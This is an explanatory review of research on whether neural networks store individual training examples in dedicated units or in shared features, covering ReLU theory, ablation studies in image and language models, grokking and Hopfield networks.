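The outcome is different if at least one unit with a positive output weight responds to all the examples with positive labels, and at least one with a negative output weight responds to all those with negative labels. The positive and negative groups of units then grow one after the other until each has fitted its labels. One unit can fit many different labels because it can respond more strongly to some examples than to others. If the four names in the room-number table were orthogonal inputs of length 1, a unit with input weights 7x₁ + 2x₂ + 9x₃ + 4x₄ and an output weight of 1 would output all four room numbers correctly.

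The condition requires an enormous network. With 20 positive labels, only about one unit in two million has a positive output weight and responds to all 20 examples at initialization. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) proves that on orthogonal data, a network much narrower than 2^(N/2) units almost certainly misses the solution with the smallest weights, whatever the scale of the initial weights.

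Narrower networks still share their units between training examples. Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) proved in *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* that, in the limit of initial weights shrinking to zero, the units in these networks switch on one at a time. Each new unit fits about half of the remaining labels of its sign, while the units that have already grown stay fixed. In an experiment with six units and 64 orthogonal points, the loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped abruptly whenever the network fitted another group of points. The drops came at the times the theory predicted.

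The process succeeds if each example initially activates at least one unit whose output weight has the right sign. A random unit meets both requirements with probability 1/4, so m units all fail a given example with probability (3/4)^m. For a million orthogonal examples, 64 units cover every example with about 99% probability. Town and colleagues also bound the sum of squared weights, which is at most five times the minimum for labels of 1 and −1.

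The codes in this network become one-hot as the initial weights approach zero, because each unit's final weights contain only the examples it fitted. But most units are not dedicated to a single example, and the first to grow may hold a quarter of the dataset. Dedicated units can appear at the very end of training, when a unit switches on to fit a single leftover example.

Inputs need not be exactly orthogonal for training to succeed with so few units. *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) proved that about log N units suffice for random data if d is at least of order N². This holds at any initial scale, provided each unit's output weight starts at least as large as the length of its input weights. In an experiment with 75 random inputs in 150 dimensions, Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion trained 200 units, more than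 enough for one per input. The units gathered around two directions, which accounted for about 80% of the variation in the final weights.

When inputs are highly correlated, the early turning may leave all units pointing in one direction, after which the network can no longer fit its training data. *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024) proves a related result for a restricted type of data. With more than about d³ log d examples and small initial weights, the network comes close to an ordinary least-squares fit however many units it has, so spare units alone don't make it memorise.

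### Why copying images and predicting numbers differ

The results for the denoiser and the number-predicting network differ because one task requires images as outputs and the other requires single numbers. A unit always adds a multiple of the same output weights. When the output is one number, changing the multiple gives a different answer, so one unit can serve many examples. But one unit cannot produce two images that are not multiples of each other. Copying N linearly independent images takes at least N units, so sharing units between images would not reduce the number needed below one per image.

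The shared unit also needs smaller weights. For the four rooms, dedicated units need a sum of squared weights of at least 2 × (7 + 2 + 9 + 4) = 44, while the shared unit needs only 2 × √(7² + 2² + 9² + 4²) ≈ 24.5. The gap widens with more examples. For a million labels, half of them 1 and half −1, dedicated units need a sum of at least 2 million, while shared units need about 2,800.

For copying, dedicated units minimise the sum of squared weights. If N orthogonal images have length 1 and there is no noise, a standard inequality for matrix norms shows that this sum must be at least 2N for exact copying. A network achieves this minimum only if the codes of the N images are orthogonal. Orthogonal ReLU codes cannot share a unit, so every unit that responds to any of the images must be dedicated to one. The same pressure towards small weights therefore leads to dedicated units in copying, but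 shared units in the other task.

Classification lies between the two, because all examples of a class have the same answer. *Neural Collapse under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (2025) shows that when classes are easy to separate, gradient flow leads to neural collapse, in which the codes of all examples in a class become alike. Neurons specialise on single examples when a class contains just one. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026), gradient descent on two examples with opposite labels makes each neuron respond to only one of them. Neurons shared within a class would behave the same way here, so this result does not show a general tendency towards dedicated neurons.

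### Initial weights, weight decay and the optimiser

Large initial weights prevent both kinds of specialisation. The network can then fit its labels by changing each weight only slightly, which researchers call lazy training. The units stay close to their random starting directions, so each remains active for about half of the examples. The network behaves like a kernel method with a fixed measure of similarity. Boursier, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion found that it reaches zero loss much faster, since its units don't have to grow from a tiny size first.

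Weight decay can undo lazy training, but slowly. Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues trained 100 units on five-dimensional inputs with a very small weight decay and tracked the effective rank of the hidden weights, roughly the number of independent directions they span. With small initial weights, the rank fell within 1,000 passes through the data. With large initial weights, the network had fitted its labels by about that time, but the hidden weights still spanned all five directions, and the rank fell only after about ten million passes.

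Weight decay favours few directions because of how a ReLU unit scales. Doubling a unit's input weights and halving its output weight leaves its contribution to the network's output unchanged, so weight decay adjusts the two until they are equally large. The total penalty is then proportional to the sum, over all units, of the size of the input weights times the size of the output weight. Penalising a plain sum, unlike penalising a sum of squares, tends to set many terms to exactly zero.

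Using fewer directions does not always make the weights smaller. For one family of datasets, Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues proved that a network with small initial weights ends up with all its active units pointing in one direction, although a solution with two directions would have smaller weights overall. The units' early turning fixes their directions before weight decay can have much influence.

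The optimiser affects how much the outcome of training depends on the initial weights. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) compared networks that all reached more than 99.5% training accuracy under plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Their test accuracy ranged from 85.0% with the smallest initial weights to 58.6% with the largest. With Adam, AdamW and Muon, the same range of initial weights changed test accuracy by less than five percentage points. With SGD, training longer hardly helped, but a larger learning rate combined with moderate weight decay did. These results suggest that findings for gradient flow from tiny weights may not carry over to networks trained with Adam, although accuracy measurements can't show what individual units were doing.

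Adam can also push a network towards memorisation. *Understanding the Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Adam in Learning Neural Networks* (2025) analyses data in which each example combines a feature shared by its class with its own noise. Adam changes every weight by a similar amount, even where the gradient is small, so the noise in one example can change many weights at once when that example appears in a batch. The shared feature affects fewer weights but is reinforced in every batch. With large batches, each pass through the data has few steps, so the feature is reinforced less often and the network learns the noise faster than the feature. However, the noise can be stored across many units, so fast memorisation doesn't imply one unit per example.

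### When sparse features predict worse

Training that gathers units into a few directions is often described as feature learning. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues, 2022) found that it can produce worse predictions than lazy training.

When a wide ReLU network learns a function from N points on a sphere, with weight decay or small initial weights, its units collapse onto a limited number of directions. This number grows in proportion to N, with at most one direction per example. The network therefore has about as many distinct units as a lookup table, but each unit responds to many examples rather than one. Without a bias, each unit is active on half of the sphere and so for about half of the examples.

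This leaves the prediction with a limited number of kinks, whose positions depend on the training points. If the true function is smooth, the kinks are errors. Lazy training spreads its units over all directions and gives a smoother prediction. In five dimensions, Petrini and colleagues predict that the error for a very smooth function shrinks with the number of training examples N as N^(−2.5) for lazy training and as N^(−1.75) for feature learning. Ten times as many examples would reduce the error by a factor of about 316 with lazy training and 56 with feature learning. Their simulations matched the predicted rates. For rougher functions, both methods improve at the same rate.

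Fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from every pixel, also made more errors with feature learning than with lazy training on standard image datasets, including CIFAR-10. With feature learning, their outputs changed more when the researchers slightly warped an image without changing what it showed. A small set of fixed directions seems poorly suited to keeping outputs stable under such warping.

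Feature learning works better when the answer depends on only a few directions in the input, because training can then make the units less sensitive to the irrelevant ones. It also improves modern image networks, in which each unit takes input from a small patch of the picture. Petrini and colleagues say that this difference is still unexplained.

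## What has been found in trained networks

Researchers have searched for stored training examples in image classifiers, image generators and language models. They often find a small group of units that a network needs in order to recall a particular example, but most of these units serve other examples too. None of the studies below shows a unit in a large network that both fires for only one training example and is needed to recall it.

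### What would count as evidence

A dedicated neuron must be selective, firing for only one training example. It must also have a causal effect, so that setting its activation to zero (ablation) makes the network fail on that example but not on the others. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) apply similar tests to features in a language model. They check that the relevant concept is present whenever a feature is active, and that changing the feature's activation changes the model's behaviour accordingly.

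A unit may fire for only one example, or its removal may change only one prediction, and it can pass either of these tests while failing the other. If a unit fires for one example but has output weights close to zero, removing it has almost no effect. The reverse case is more misleading. Suppose a unit adds 2 to the score of the correct class for 100 images. With the unit in place, the correct class leads by 10 in 99 of them and by 1 in the last. Removing the unit changes only the last prediction, although the unit fires for all 100 images.

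Selectivity is hard to test on a large dataset, which weakens Olah's objection that researchers would have noticed such neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long learned list. In their largest autoencoder, about 65% of the 34 million features never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues expect better training to reduce this number, which suggests that many of these features are probably useless. But some could stand for a single rare passage.

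Ablation avoids this problem because the search can start from an example that the network has demonstrably memorised. Researchers look for the units needed to recall it, which will fire on that example even if they rarely fire otherwise.

### Mislabelled images in classifiers

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) gave 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images random wrong labels, which a network can learn only by memorising them. They trained a ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, until it fitted almost all the labels. Its units are channels, each of which applies the same weights at every position in the image.

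One experiment set channels to zero one at a time until the network's prediction for a chosen training image changed. Each step removed the channel that was most important for that image and least important for a random batch of other training images. Across 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled images, the prediction changed after an average of 5.1 removals for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. Over 90% of the mislabelled images needed fewer than ten. Accuracy on the other training images was about 10% higher after the removals for mislabelled images than after those for correctly labelled ones.

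Mislabelled images share the channels they depend on. Of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, 5,000 had wrong labels, while the usual ResNet-9 has only about 2,200 channels. If each mislabelled image depends on 5.1 channels, the average channel is critical for about 11 mislabelled images.

The low number of removals may also have a simpler cause. To give a wrong label, the network has to override everything the image has in common with its true class, so the wrong label probably wins by a small margin, and removing almost any channel that supports it may be enough to change the prediction. So the number of removals measures how fragile a prediction is as well as how few units produce it.

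The same ambiguity affects natural examples. *FairDropout* (2025) repeats the test with a larger network, ResNet-50, on 100 CelebA photographs from an under-represented group and 100 from other groups. Predictions for the under-represented group changed after considerably fewer removals. *FairDropout* interprets this as a sign of memorisation, but the predictions would also change easily if the network had learned weak general features for a group with few training examples.

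Maini and colleagues also tested whether a single layer stores the wrong labels. They reset one layer of the trained network to its initial random weights, froze the other layers and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the retraining had not included those images. If the layer had contained a dedicated unit for each mislabelled image, the reset would have erased those units and the retraining would not have restored them. The channels that the ablation search picked were also spread across several layers.

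### Selective units in image encoders

A self-supervised encoder learns from images without labels. One common method, SimCLR, trains it to produce similar codes for altered copies of the same image, such as different crops, and different codes for different images. The encoder has to distinguish every image from every other, so there is less pressure for images of the same class to share units than in a classifier.

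Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, measured the selectivity of single units in such encoders. Let μ_max be a unit's average activation on altered copies of the training image that activates it most, and μ_rest its average activation on all the other images. Their score is

UnitMem = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

It is 0 if the unit responds equally to all images and 1 if only one image activates it.

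They trained one ResNet-9 with SimCLR and another with labels, and scored the units on 10,000 images from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They also calculated a version of the score for whole classes. Without labels, most units in every layer were more selective for a single image than for a class. With labels, this was slightly true in the first layers, but most units in the later layers were more selective for a class. This agrees with the theory that training with labels makes units more likely to be shared within a class.

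A score close to 1 doesn't prove that a unit is dedicated, because a small number of other strong responses barely raises the average μ_rest. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on 100 of the 10,000 images and 0 on the others. Then μ_rest is 99/9,999, or about 0.01, and UnitMem is 0.98. The class score will show this if the 100 images form a class, but both scores can be misleading if the images share some other property, such as an unusual background.

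Wang and colleagues also removed units from an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how accurately a simple classifier could recognise images using the encoder's output. They used test images from CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL-10 (another set of objects and animals).

| Units removed from each layer | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 78.2% | 69.1% |
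| 10% with the lowest UnitMem | 62.6% | 72.3% | 59.3% |
| 10% at random | 58.1% | 67.0% | 55.7% |
| 10% with the highest UnitMem | 53.0% | 63.8% | 50.9% |

Removing the most selective units reduced accuracy the most. Wang and colleagues had expected this, since earlier work had found that memorisation helps such encoders with new tasks. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that each of these units is dedicated to one training image. A unit that fires for only one of tens of thousands of training images should respond to very few new images, so removing a few hundred such units should barely change accuracy. The units with the highest selectivity scores must therefore respond to many new images, including house numbers from a dataset the encoder never saw. The experiment also did not measure recall, because it did not test whether removing a unit makes the encoder lose the training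 image that the unit responded to most.

### The dispute over image generators

One claim of localised memory concerns Stable Diffusion 1.4, which for some prompts reproduces a training image almost exactly, whatever random noise it starts from. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) used 500 such prompts to search for the neurons responsible. They searched the value mappings in the cross-attention layers. The prompt influences the image through these layers, and the value mappings carry the prompt's content.

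For each prompt, the method first switches off neurons whose activation is at least five standard deviations from its usual level. It then lowers this threshold until the model stops heading towards the same picture from different starting noise. Finally, it switches neurons back on, first by layer and then one by one, and leaves off only those that must stay off to prevent the copying.

For images that the model copied exactly, the median number of neurons left was 4. For 28 prompts, switching off a single neuron was enough. Switching off the identified neurons lowered the median similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09 (1 means identical), while switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 0.80. For images copied only in part, such as those with a fixed layout but varying details, the median was 21 neurons, and about a third of these images had 50 or more.

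These neurons pass the causal test but fail the selectivity test, because an image can depend on a single neuron that other images also depend on. Two neurons in the first value layer accounted for 17% of the prompts that produced exact copies of training images. One is associated with pictures of people and the other with podcast covers.

Hintersdorf and colleagues also warned that these neurons may only trigger the copying, which other parts of the model then carry out. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Finding Dori* by switching off the located neurons. They then adjusted the text embedding, the list of numbers that represents the prompt inside the model, in 50 small steps to make the model produce the training image again. They did the same after using Wanda, a method that removes individual weights in the model's fully connected layers. The table shows the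 share of images that the model reproduced in at least one of ten attempts.

| Images and model | Original prompt | Adjusted embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised, model intact | 98% | – |
| Memorised, NeMo's neurons off | 20% | 99% |
| Memorised, Wanda's weights off | 0% | 72% |
| Not memorised, model intact | 0% | 0% |

The last row is a control, needed because a long enough search can make the model produce any image. For images the model has not memorised, the search reliably takes more than 500 steps. The quick recovery of the memorised images shows that the model still contained them after the ablation.

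For one image, the search also found 100 embeddings that produced it, each from a different random starting point. Their activations differed about as much as those for 100 prompts that produce different images. The weights that NeMo and Wanda selected for removal overlapped about as much for different triggers of that one image as for different images. Kowalczuk and colleagues could remove the images reliably only by retraining the whole model against such embeddings, which reduced the share it could reproduce to 2% without making its other images worse. They concluded that memorisation in these models is not local.

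The experiments show that the located neurons do not contain the images, but they are weaker evidence against a dedicated unit elsewhere in the model. Kowalczuk and colleagues compared activations by their distance across a whole layer, and a single unit that fired for all 100 embeddings would hardly change that distance. They also made the comparison at the first denoising step, when the picture is still almost pure noise, whereas a template unit might respond only once the image has started to appear. They suggest there are so many triggers because each only has to steer the model towards the spiky activations that Zhang and colleagues use to detect memorised images.

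Both studies examine images that were repeated unusually often in the training data. Newer models train on data with fewer duplicates and memorise less. Hintersdorf and colleagues found no properly memorised prompts in Stable Diffusion 2. Kowalczuk and colleagues found some in version 2.0, but switching off the located neurons failed to remove the memorisation there too. The theory of small denoisers most strongly predicts a dedicated unit for images that are repeated often. If those images don't have one, images that appeared once are even less likely to.

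### Memorised text in language models

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, first checked whether researchers could find text that is stored in a small share of a model's neurons. They took 156 sentences about things that became widely known in 2021 and four language models trained on older text. For each sentence, they picked a random 0.1% or 1% of a model's MLP neurons and trained only the output weights of those neurons until the model could recite the sentence. In GPT-2 XL, 0.1% is about 300 neurons.

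They then tested five methods for locating the chosen neurons. The best, called Hard Concrete, learns which neurons can be removed while the model still reproduces the sentence. When the sentence was stored in 0.1% of the neurons and the method could select 0.5%, it found more than 80% of the chosen neurons in three of the four models. Localised storage is therefore detectable, at least when it involves a few hundred neurons and no other part of the model has learned the sentence.

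The results were less clear for text that the models had memorised in their original training. Chang and colleagues collected passages of this kind, located neurons for one passage at a time and switched off 0.5% of the neurons in nearly every layer. The table shows the resulting drop, in percentage points, in the share of tokens predicted correctly.

| Model | Target passage | Other memorised passages | Target passage, random neurons off |
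|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 57.1 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 53.2 | 10.5 | 0.3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 57.7 | 14.7 | 0.2 |

The located neurons clearly matter more for the target passage than for other passages. But GPT-2 XL still predicted a large part of the target with about 1,500 neurons switched off. Switching off the same number in a single layer was usually much less effective. The neurons for one mailing address also affected other addresses, and there was similar overlap between poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues could not tell whether the method had failed to separate the passages or the model stored them in shared neurons.

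This is hard to settle because, as *LACUNA* (2026) explains, judging one localisation method by the neurons that another selects measures only whether the two agree. Researchers need a model in which they already know where the data is stored. Chang and colleagues made such models by injecting sentences, but *LACUNA* objects that the injection did not balance the new sentence against ordinary language modelling. For *LACUNA*'s own test models, the researchers chose which parameters would store the data before training on it.

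A passage of natural text may have no single location because the model doesn't need to store all of it. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, trained pairs of Pythia models from the same starting point on nearly the same data. One model in each pair also saw new 256-token passages at controlled intervals, so the difference between the two shows what that model learned from those passages.

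The model with 6.9 billion parameters memorised little of a passage that appeared only once in training. With 128 sequences in each batch, it could reproduce at most about 12 consecutive tokens of a natural passage, and about 5 if the passage's tokens had been shuffled. Huang and colleagues also examined text that the original model seemed to have memorised after one appearance or very few. More than half of it followed a template whose variable parts were usually in the prompt, and most of the rest was variants of other texts or regular patterns such as number sequences.

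When passages were repeated, the models generally memorised longer stretches of natural text than of shuffled text. A table with a unique key for each passage would be expected to do the opposite, because shuffled passages have more distinctive beginnings. Natural text is easier because the model can predict part of it from its general knowledge of language. At the smallest model size, 160 million parameters, an otherwise identical model that had never seen the passages correctly predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens.

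For the other tokens, Huang and colleagues copied internal activations from the model that had memorised the passages into its twin. Copying one component's output could make the twin produce the next one or two tokens of a passage, but almost never four. When they copied only a component's input and the twin computed the output with its own weights, it still produced the right next token in more than half of the successful cases for most layers. The figure was about 30% for a few early layers, so those layers probably hold more of the new information. This narrows the search to certain layers, but even there the stored text is mixed with general processing.

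Ablation had some of the same problems in language models as in image generators. In the 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo, switching off the located neurons reduced the average match with a memorised 50-token continuation to 4 tokens. The longest match rose to 14 tokens when the prompt was shifted and to 11 when it was reworded. Ablation still did better than two methods based on further training, but the altered prompts often made the pruned model repeat itself.

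### Directions instead of neurons

These searches mostly test neurons one by one or in groups, but a network could store an example along a direction that involves many neurons. Without a ReLU, two neurons can store two examples as orthogonal codes such as (1, 1) and (1, −1). Removing either neuron then damages both examples, even though only the first example activates the direction (1, 1). The value mappings that Hintersdorf and colleagues searched have no ReLU, so there is no reason to expect their stored images to correspond to single neurons.

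Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, separated out memorised content by sorting directions in a model's weights by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move along a direction. For a single memorised example, some directions have high curvature because a small change along them destroys the exact recall. But these directions differ from one example to the next, so those that serve few examples look flat when curvature is averaged over a dataset. For instance, a direction with a curvature of 100 for one example in 10,000 and zero for the rest has an average of 0.01, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every example has an average of 1.

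To estimate the average, they ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. For each pair of a direction v in a layer's input and a direction u in its output, they estimated the curvature by multiplying the average squared input along v by the average squared gradient along u. The gradient measures how the loss responds to changes in the layer's output. They then removed the parts of the weights with the lowest estimated curvature in three layers.

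This edit reduced the share of passages the model recited exactly from 99.9% to 3.4% on a set of memorised passages, and from 99.9% to 16.1% on a separate set of historical quotations. A competing method, which learns to switch off individual weights using a list of passages to forget, reduced the share to 6% on the memorised passages but only to 60% on the quotations. Both methods made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

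The edit had a clearer benefit in an image classifier trained with 10% of its labels wrong. Before the edit, the network gave the memorised label for 81.6% of the mislabelled images; afterwards, it did so for 3.5%. It gave the true label for 66.5% of them, up from 10.5%, and its accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. Evidently, the network had learned general features that also applied to the mislabelled images, but memorisation had been overriding them.

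This shows that memorised content can be separated from general features as a group, but not how individual examples are stored within that group. A neuron dedicated to one example would look flat on average because it matters only for that example, so the edit would remove it along with any overlapping directions. The separation is also only partial. In one layer of OLMo-2, memorised text activated the flattest half of the directions only 23% more strongly than other text did.

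Some of what the edit removed was useful for more than recitation. The model kept 95% to 106% of its original scores on tests of logical reasoning, but only 66% to 74% in mathematics and 74% to 86% in factual recall. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as before but wrongly added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220. Its accuracy on rarer kinds of facts, such as who runs a company, fell by as much as 78%, while its accuracy on common kinds, such as a country's largest city, barely changed. The flat directions thus include knowledge that the model uses in many different sentences, though less often than its most general features.

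## Why more data favours shared features

A network that could memorise its training data often learns features shared by many examples instead. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues, who also devised the construction with 2N + d weights, showed that capacity alone does not determine which happens. They trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, once with the true labels and once with random ones. A small version of the Inception network, with 1.6 million weights, fitted all 50,000 training images both times. It classified 86% of new images correctly after training on true labels, but only 10%, no better than guessing, after training on random ones.

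The architecture, the optimiser and its settings were the same in both cases, and fitting random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy with random labels. The CIFAR-10 networks could also fit images of pure noise, and began to do so sooner than with randomly labelled photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images are easier to separate because they are further apart than photographs of the same class.

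These results contradicted a common explanation that networks generalise because they are too limited to fit arbitrary labels. Restrictions added during training did not account for the difference either, since the 86% came from a network trained without weight decay or randomly cropped images, and using both raised it only to 89%. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still describes the puzzle in much the same way, as a learning algorithm that generalises well even though it is not restricted to a simple class of models.

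### Shared features need smaller weights

A unit that detects a shared feature helps with every example that contains the feature, not just one as a dedicated unit does. Once enough examples contain the feature, learning it therefore incurs a smaller weight-decay penalty than memorising each example with its own unit.

In a simple example, a network must output q or −q for each of N inputs of length 1, depending on the input's label. Each input has a component of 0.1 or −0.1 along a common direction, and the sign of that component gives the label. The remaining parts of the inputs are at right angles to each other. If we ignore the overlap of 0.01 between inputs, a dedicated unit with input weights of length a and an output weight of size b produces an output of size ab. Since ab must equal q, the unit's sum of squared weights, a² + b², is at least 2q, and the minimum total for N dedicated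 units is 2qN. Two units can instead detect the shared feature, one for each sign. They receive a signal of only 0.1, so each needs ab = 10q and a sum of squared weights of at least 20q. The minimum total for the two units is therefore 40q, however many examples there are.

| Examples, N | Dedicated units | Memorising with shared units | Shared feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20q | 9q | 40q |
| 20 | 40q | 13q | 40q |
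| 200 | 400q | 40q | 40q |
| 10,000 | 20,000q | 283q | 40q |

The third column is for a network that ignores the common direction but uses one unit for all the examples with the same label. Its weight-decay penalty is about 2.8q√N. This is lower than the penalty for using the feature up to 200 examples, while dedicated units lose their advantage at 20. So when the output is a single number, weight decay favours the feature over one neuron per example with far fewer examples than it takes to favour the feature over memorisation in general.

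*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of argument to explain grokking, the delayed switch from memorising to generalising. A circuit is a part of the network that computes answers from inputs, and the paper calls it efficient if it produces large logits, the scores for the possible answers, with small weights. Even after a network gets every training example right, larger logits still reduce the loss by making its answers more confident, but weight decay penalises the larger weights needed to produce them. An efficient circuit needs less additional weight for the same increase in logits, so it gradually replaces an inefficient one.

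A memorising circuit needs larger weights for almost every example added to the training set, whereas a general circuit already gives the right answer for new examples. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. For grokking to occur above this size, the network must also learn the general circuit more slowly. Varma and colleagues checked this in a simulation using two fixed lookup tables with adjustable strengths, one general and one not. When the general table was more efficient but slower to learn, the loss on new inputs fell after a delay. When it was less efficient, that loss never fell, and when both tables were equally fast to learn, there was no delay.

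They then trained small transformers on addition modulo 113. As the number of examples grew, networks trained on random labels, which can only memorise, needed larger weights to produce the same logits, but networks that used the general method did not. The results varied considerably with the random initial weights, and the most efficient memorising networks needed smaller weights than some that used the general method.

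In another experiment, Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned the general method from all 12,769 pairs of numbers and continued training them on only some of those pairs. Below a critical number of pairs, accuracy on the others fell to almost zero, although the general method still gave the right answer for every training example. They call this ungrokking. As they had predicted, the critical number was the same for all strengths of weight decay, because stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both circuits without changing which circuit has the smaller penalty.

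The two circuits should be about equally strong close to the critical size. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch with 1,500 to 2,050 examples each, and at least six settled at an intermediate accuracy, such as 83%.

Weight decay cannot be the whole explanation, because grokking also happens without it, though more slowly, and the Inception network generalised well without it. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself also tends towards efficient circuits. They also point out that modular addition is unusual because it has no circuits between a slow, general one and a fast, memorising one. A language model learns many skills that are general to different degrees, so its transition need not be sudden.

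### When the model is full

A shared feature can be the more efficient solution even when a network has plenty of room to memorise. Morris and colleagues studied what happens when a network runs out of room. They repeated their experiments with deduplicated web text instead of random tokens, and varied the number of 64-token sequences in the training set.

A model can predict ordinary text fairly well without having stored it, so researchers compared each small model with a better one trained on much more text. If the better model encodes a sequence in 200 bits and the small model encodes it in 150, the small model has memorised 50 bits about it. The total memorised in this sense grew with the dataset until it reached the model's capacity, then fell as the dataset kept growing.

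The loss on new text began to fall at about the same point, around 100,000 sequences, depending on the size of the model. It had risen just before that, a pattern known as double descent. Morris and colleagues suggest that this may happen because a model that can no longer store examples individually has to save space by sharing information between them. Their extraction tests are consistent with this. Models trained on very small datasets could complete every training sequence from its first 32 tokens. Models trained on large datasets completed training sequences about as often as new ones, so general knowledge of language was enough to explain their successes.

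Some of the fall in memorisation comes from how it was measured. If the small model needs 220 bits to encode a sequence and the better model it is compared with needs 200, the small model counts as having memorised nothing, even if training on that sequence helped it. The experiment also changes two things at once, because a dataset large enough to fill a model also repeats each common feature many times. The toy networks with two hidden units learned features after each had occurred about ten times in the data.

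### A race between two processes

Networks can generalise even when they have enough capacity to memorise their training data. Song and Ye estimated that a small transformer with about 55,000 parameters could store all the training labels for division modulo 113. Models well above this size still generalised immediately, without first memorising the training set.

Song and Ye explain this by how long memorising and generalising each take. A model should generalise immediately if memorising takes longer, and memorise first and grok later if it takes less time. They define the memorisation time as the number of epochs (passes through the training data) a model needs to reach 99% accuracy on an equivalent dataset with random labels, and the generalisation time as the number it needs to reach 99% accuracy on unseen examples of the real task. They measured both for a range of model sizes and the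 ten primes p from 97 to 139, with ten random starts for each combination.

For a model with P parameters, the averages roughly follow two formulas:

memorisation time = 2.94 e^(15.5f)

generalisation time = 8.02 × 10⁸ × p^(−0.452) × P^(−1.11)

Here f is the fraction of the model's capacity that the labels would fill. For a model with 300,000 parameters, the formulas give:

| Prime, p | Training examples | Epochs to memorise | Epochs to generalise |
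|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 4,656 | 22 | 84 |
| 113 | 6,328 | 51 | 79 |
| 139 | 9,591 | 267 | 72 |

Doubling the number of examples makes memorisation take twelve times as many epochs but barely changes how many generalisation takes. Each epoch also contains twice as many examples, so memorisation requires processing about 25 times as many examples in total, and generalisation less than twice as many. For the largest prime, the labels fill only 29% of the model's capacity, so memorisation slows down long before the model is full.

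In Song and Ye's simplified model, memorisation slows down because examples that share parameters repeatedly interfere with each other. Dedicated units would avoid this interference, but each would receive a training signal from only one example per epoch, whereas a shared feature receives one from every example that contains it.

The model size at which the two measured times were equal predicted the size at which grokking began. Across the ten primes, the predicted and actual sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, but grokking typically began in models about 32% smaller than predicted.

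The formulas also imply that grokking disappears for large datasets. Small models generalise first because they memorise slowly. Very large models should also generalise first, because generalisation time keeps falling with size while memorisation time levels off at about three epochs. Only models between these sizes should grok, and this range narrows as p increases, vanishing at about p = 168 (95% interval 149 to 193). When Song and Ye tested larger primes, some model sizes still grokked consistently at 173, 181 and 191, but none did at 193, 197 or 199.

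The predicted trend was right, but the exact limit was wrong. The formulas also need new constants for each task and training setup, and tests with different depths and initial weights were inconclusive. A model may also be memorising while it learns the general method, so the measured generalisation time is not a pure measure of how long generalising takes.

### Examples that merge into features

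Shared features can also prevail without weight decay or differences in learning speed. A Hopfield network is an associative memory in which every unit is either +1 or −1. The connection between two units is the number of stored examples in which they have the same value minus the number in which they differ. An example is stable if it stays almost unchanged when each unit repeatedly takes the sign of its weighted input. A network of m units can store about 0.138m random examples.

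In *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples* (2024), Kalaj, Lauditi and colleagues stored examples built from hidden features. Each feature is a random list of m values, each +1 or −1. To make an example, they gave a few features random signs, added them up and kept only the sign of each entry. They simulated 32,000 units and increased the number of examples.

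At first, the network stored the examples like any other patterns. As more were added, the examples became unstable, and later the features became stable, although the network had never received one on its own. With still more data, the training examples became stable again, and so did new examples made from the same features. Kalaj and colleagues argue that a different mechanism must make the training examples stable this time, because the network now responds to them and to new examples in the same way.

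A simplified calculation without the final sign step shows why this happens. Suppose there are 100 features and 10,000 examples with three features each. Each feature occurs in 300 examples and contributes the same pattern to the connections whether its sign is positive or negative, so its contributions add up to 300. Each pair of features occurs together in only about six examples, with random signs that mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 2.5. The connections are therefore almost the same as if the network had stored the 100 features directly, and the network can then hold combinations of them whether or not they were in the training set.

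The number of features, rather than the number of examples, now limits the memory. The network can handle a number of features proportional to m if each example combines a few of them, but only proportional to √m if every example combines all of them. Combinations of more features also need more training examples before they become stable.

### Where the explanations disagree

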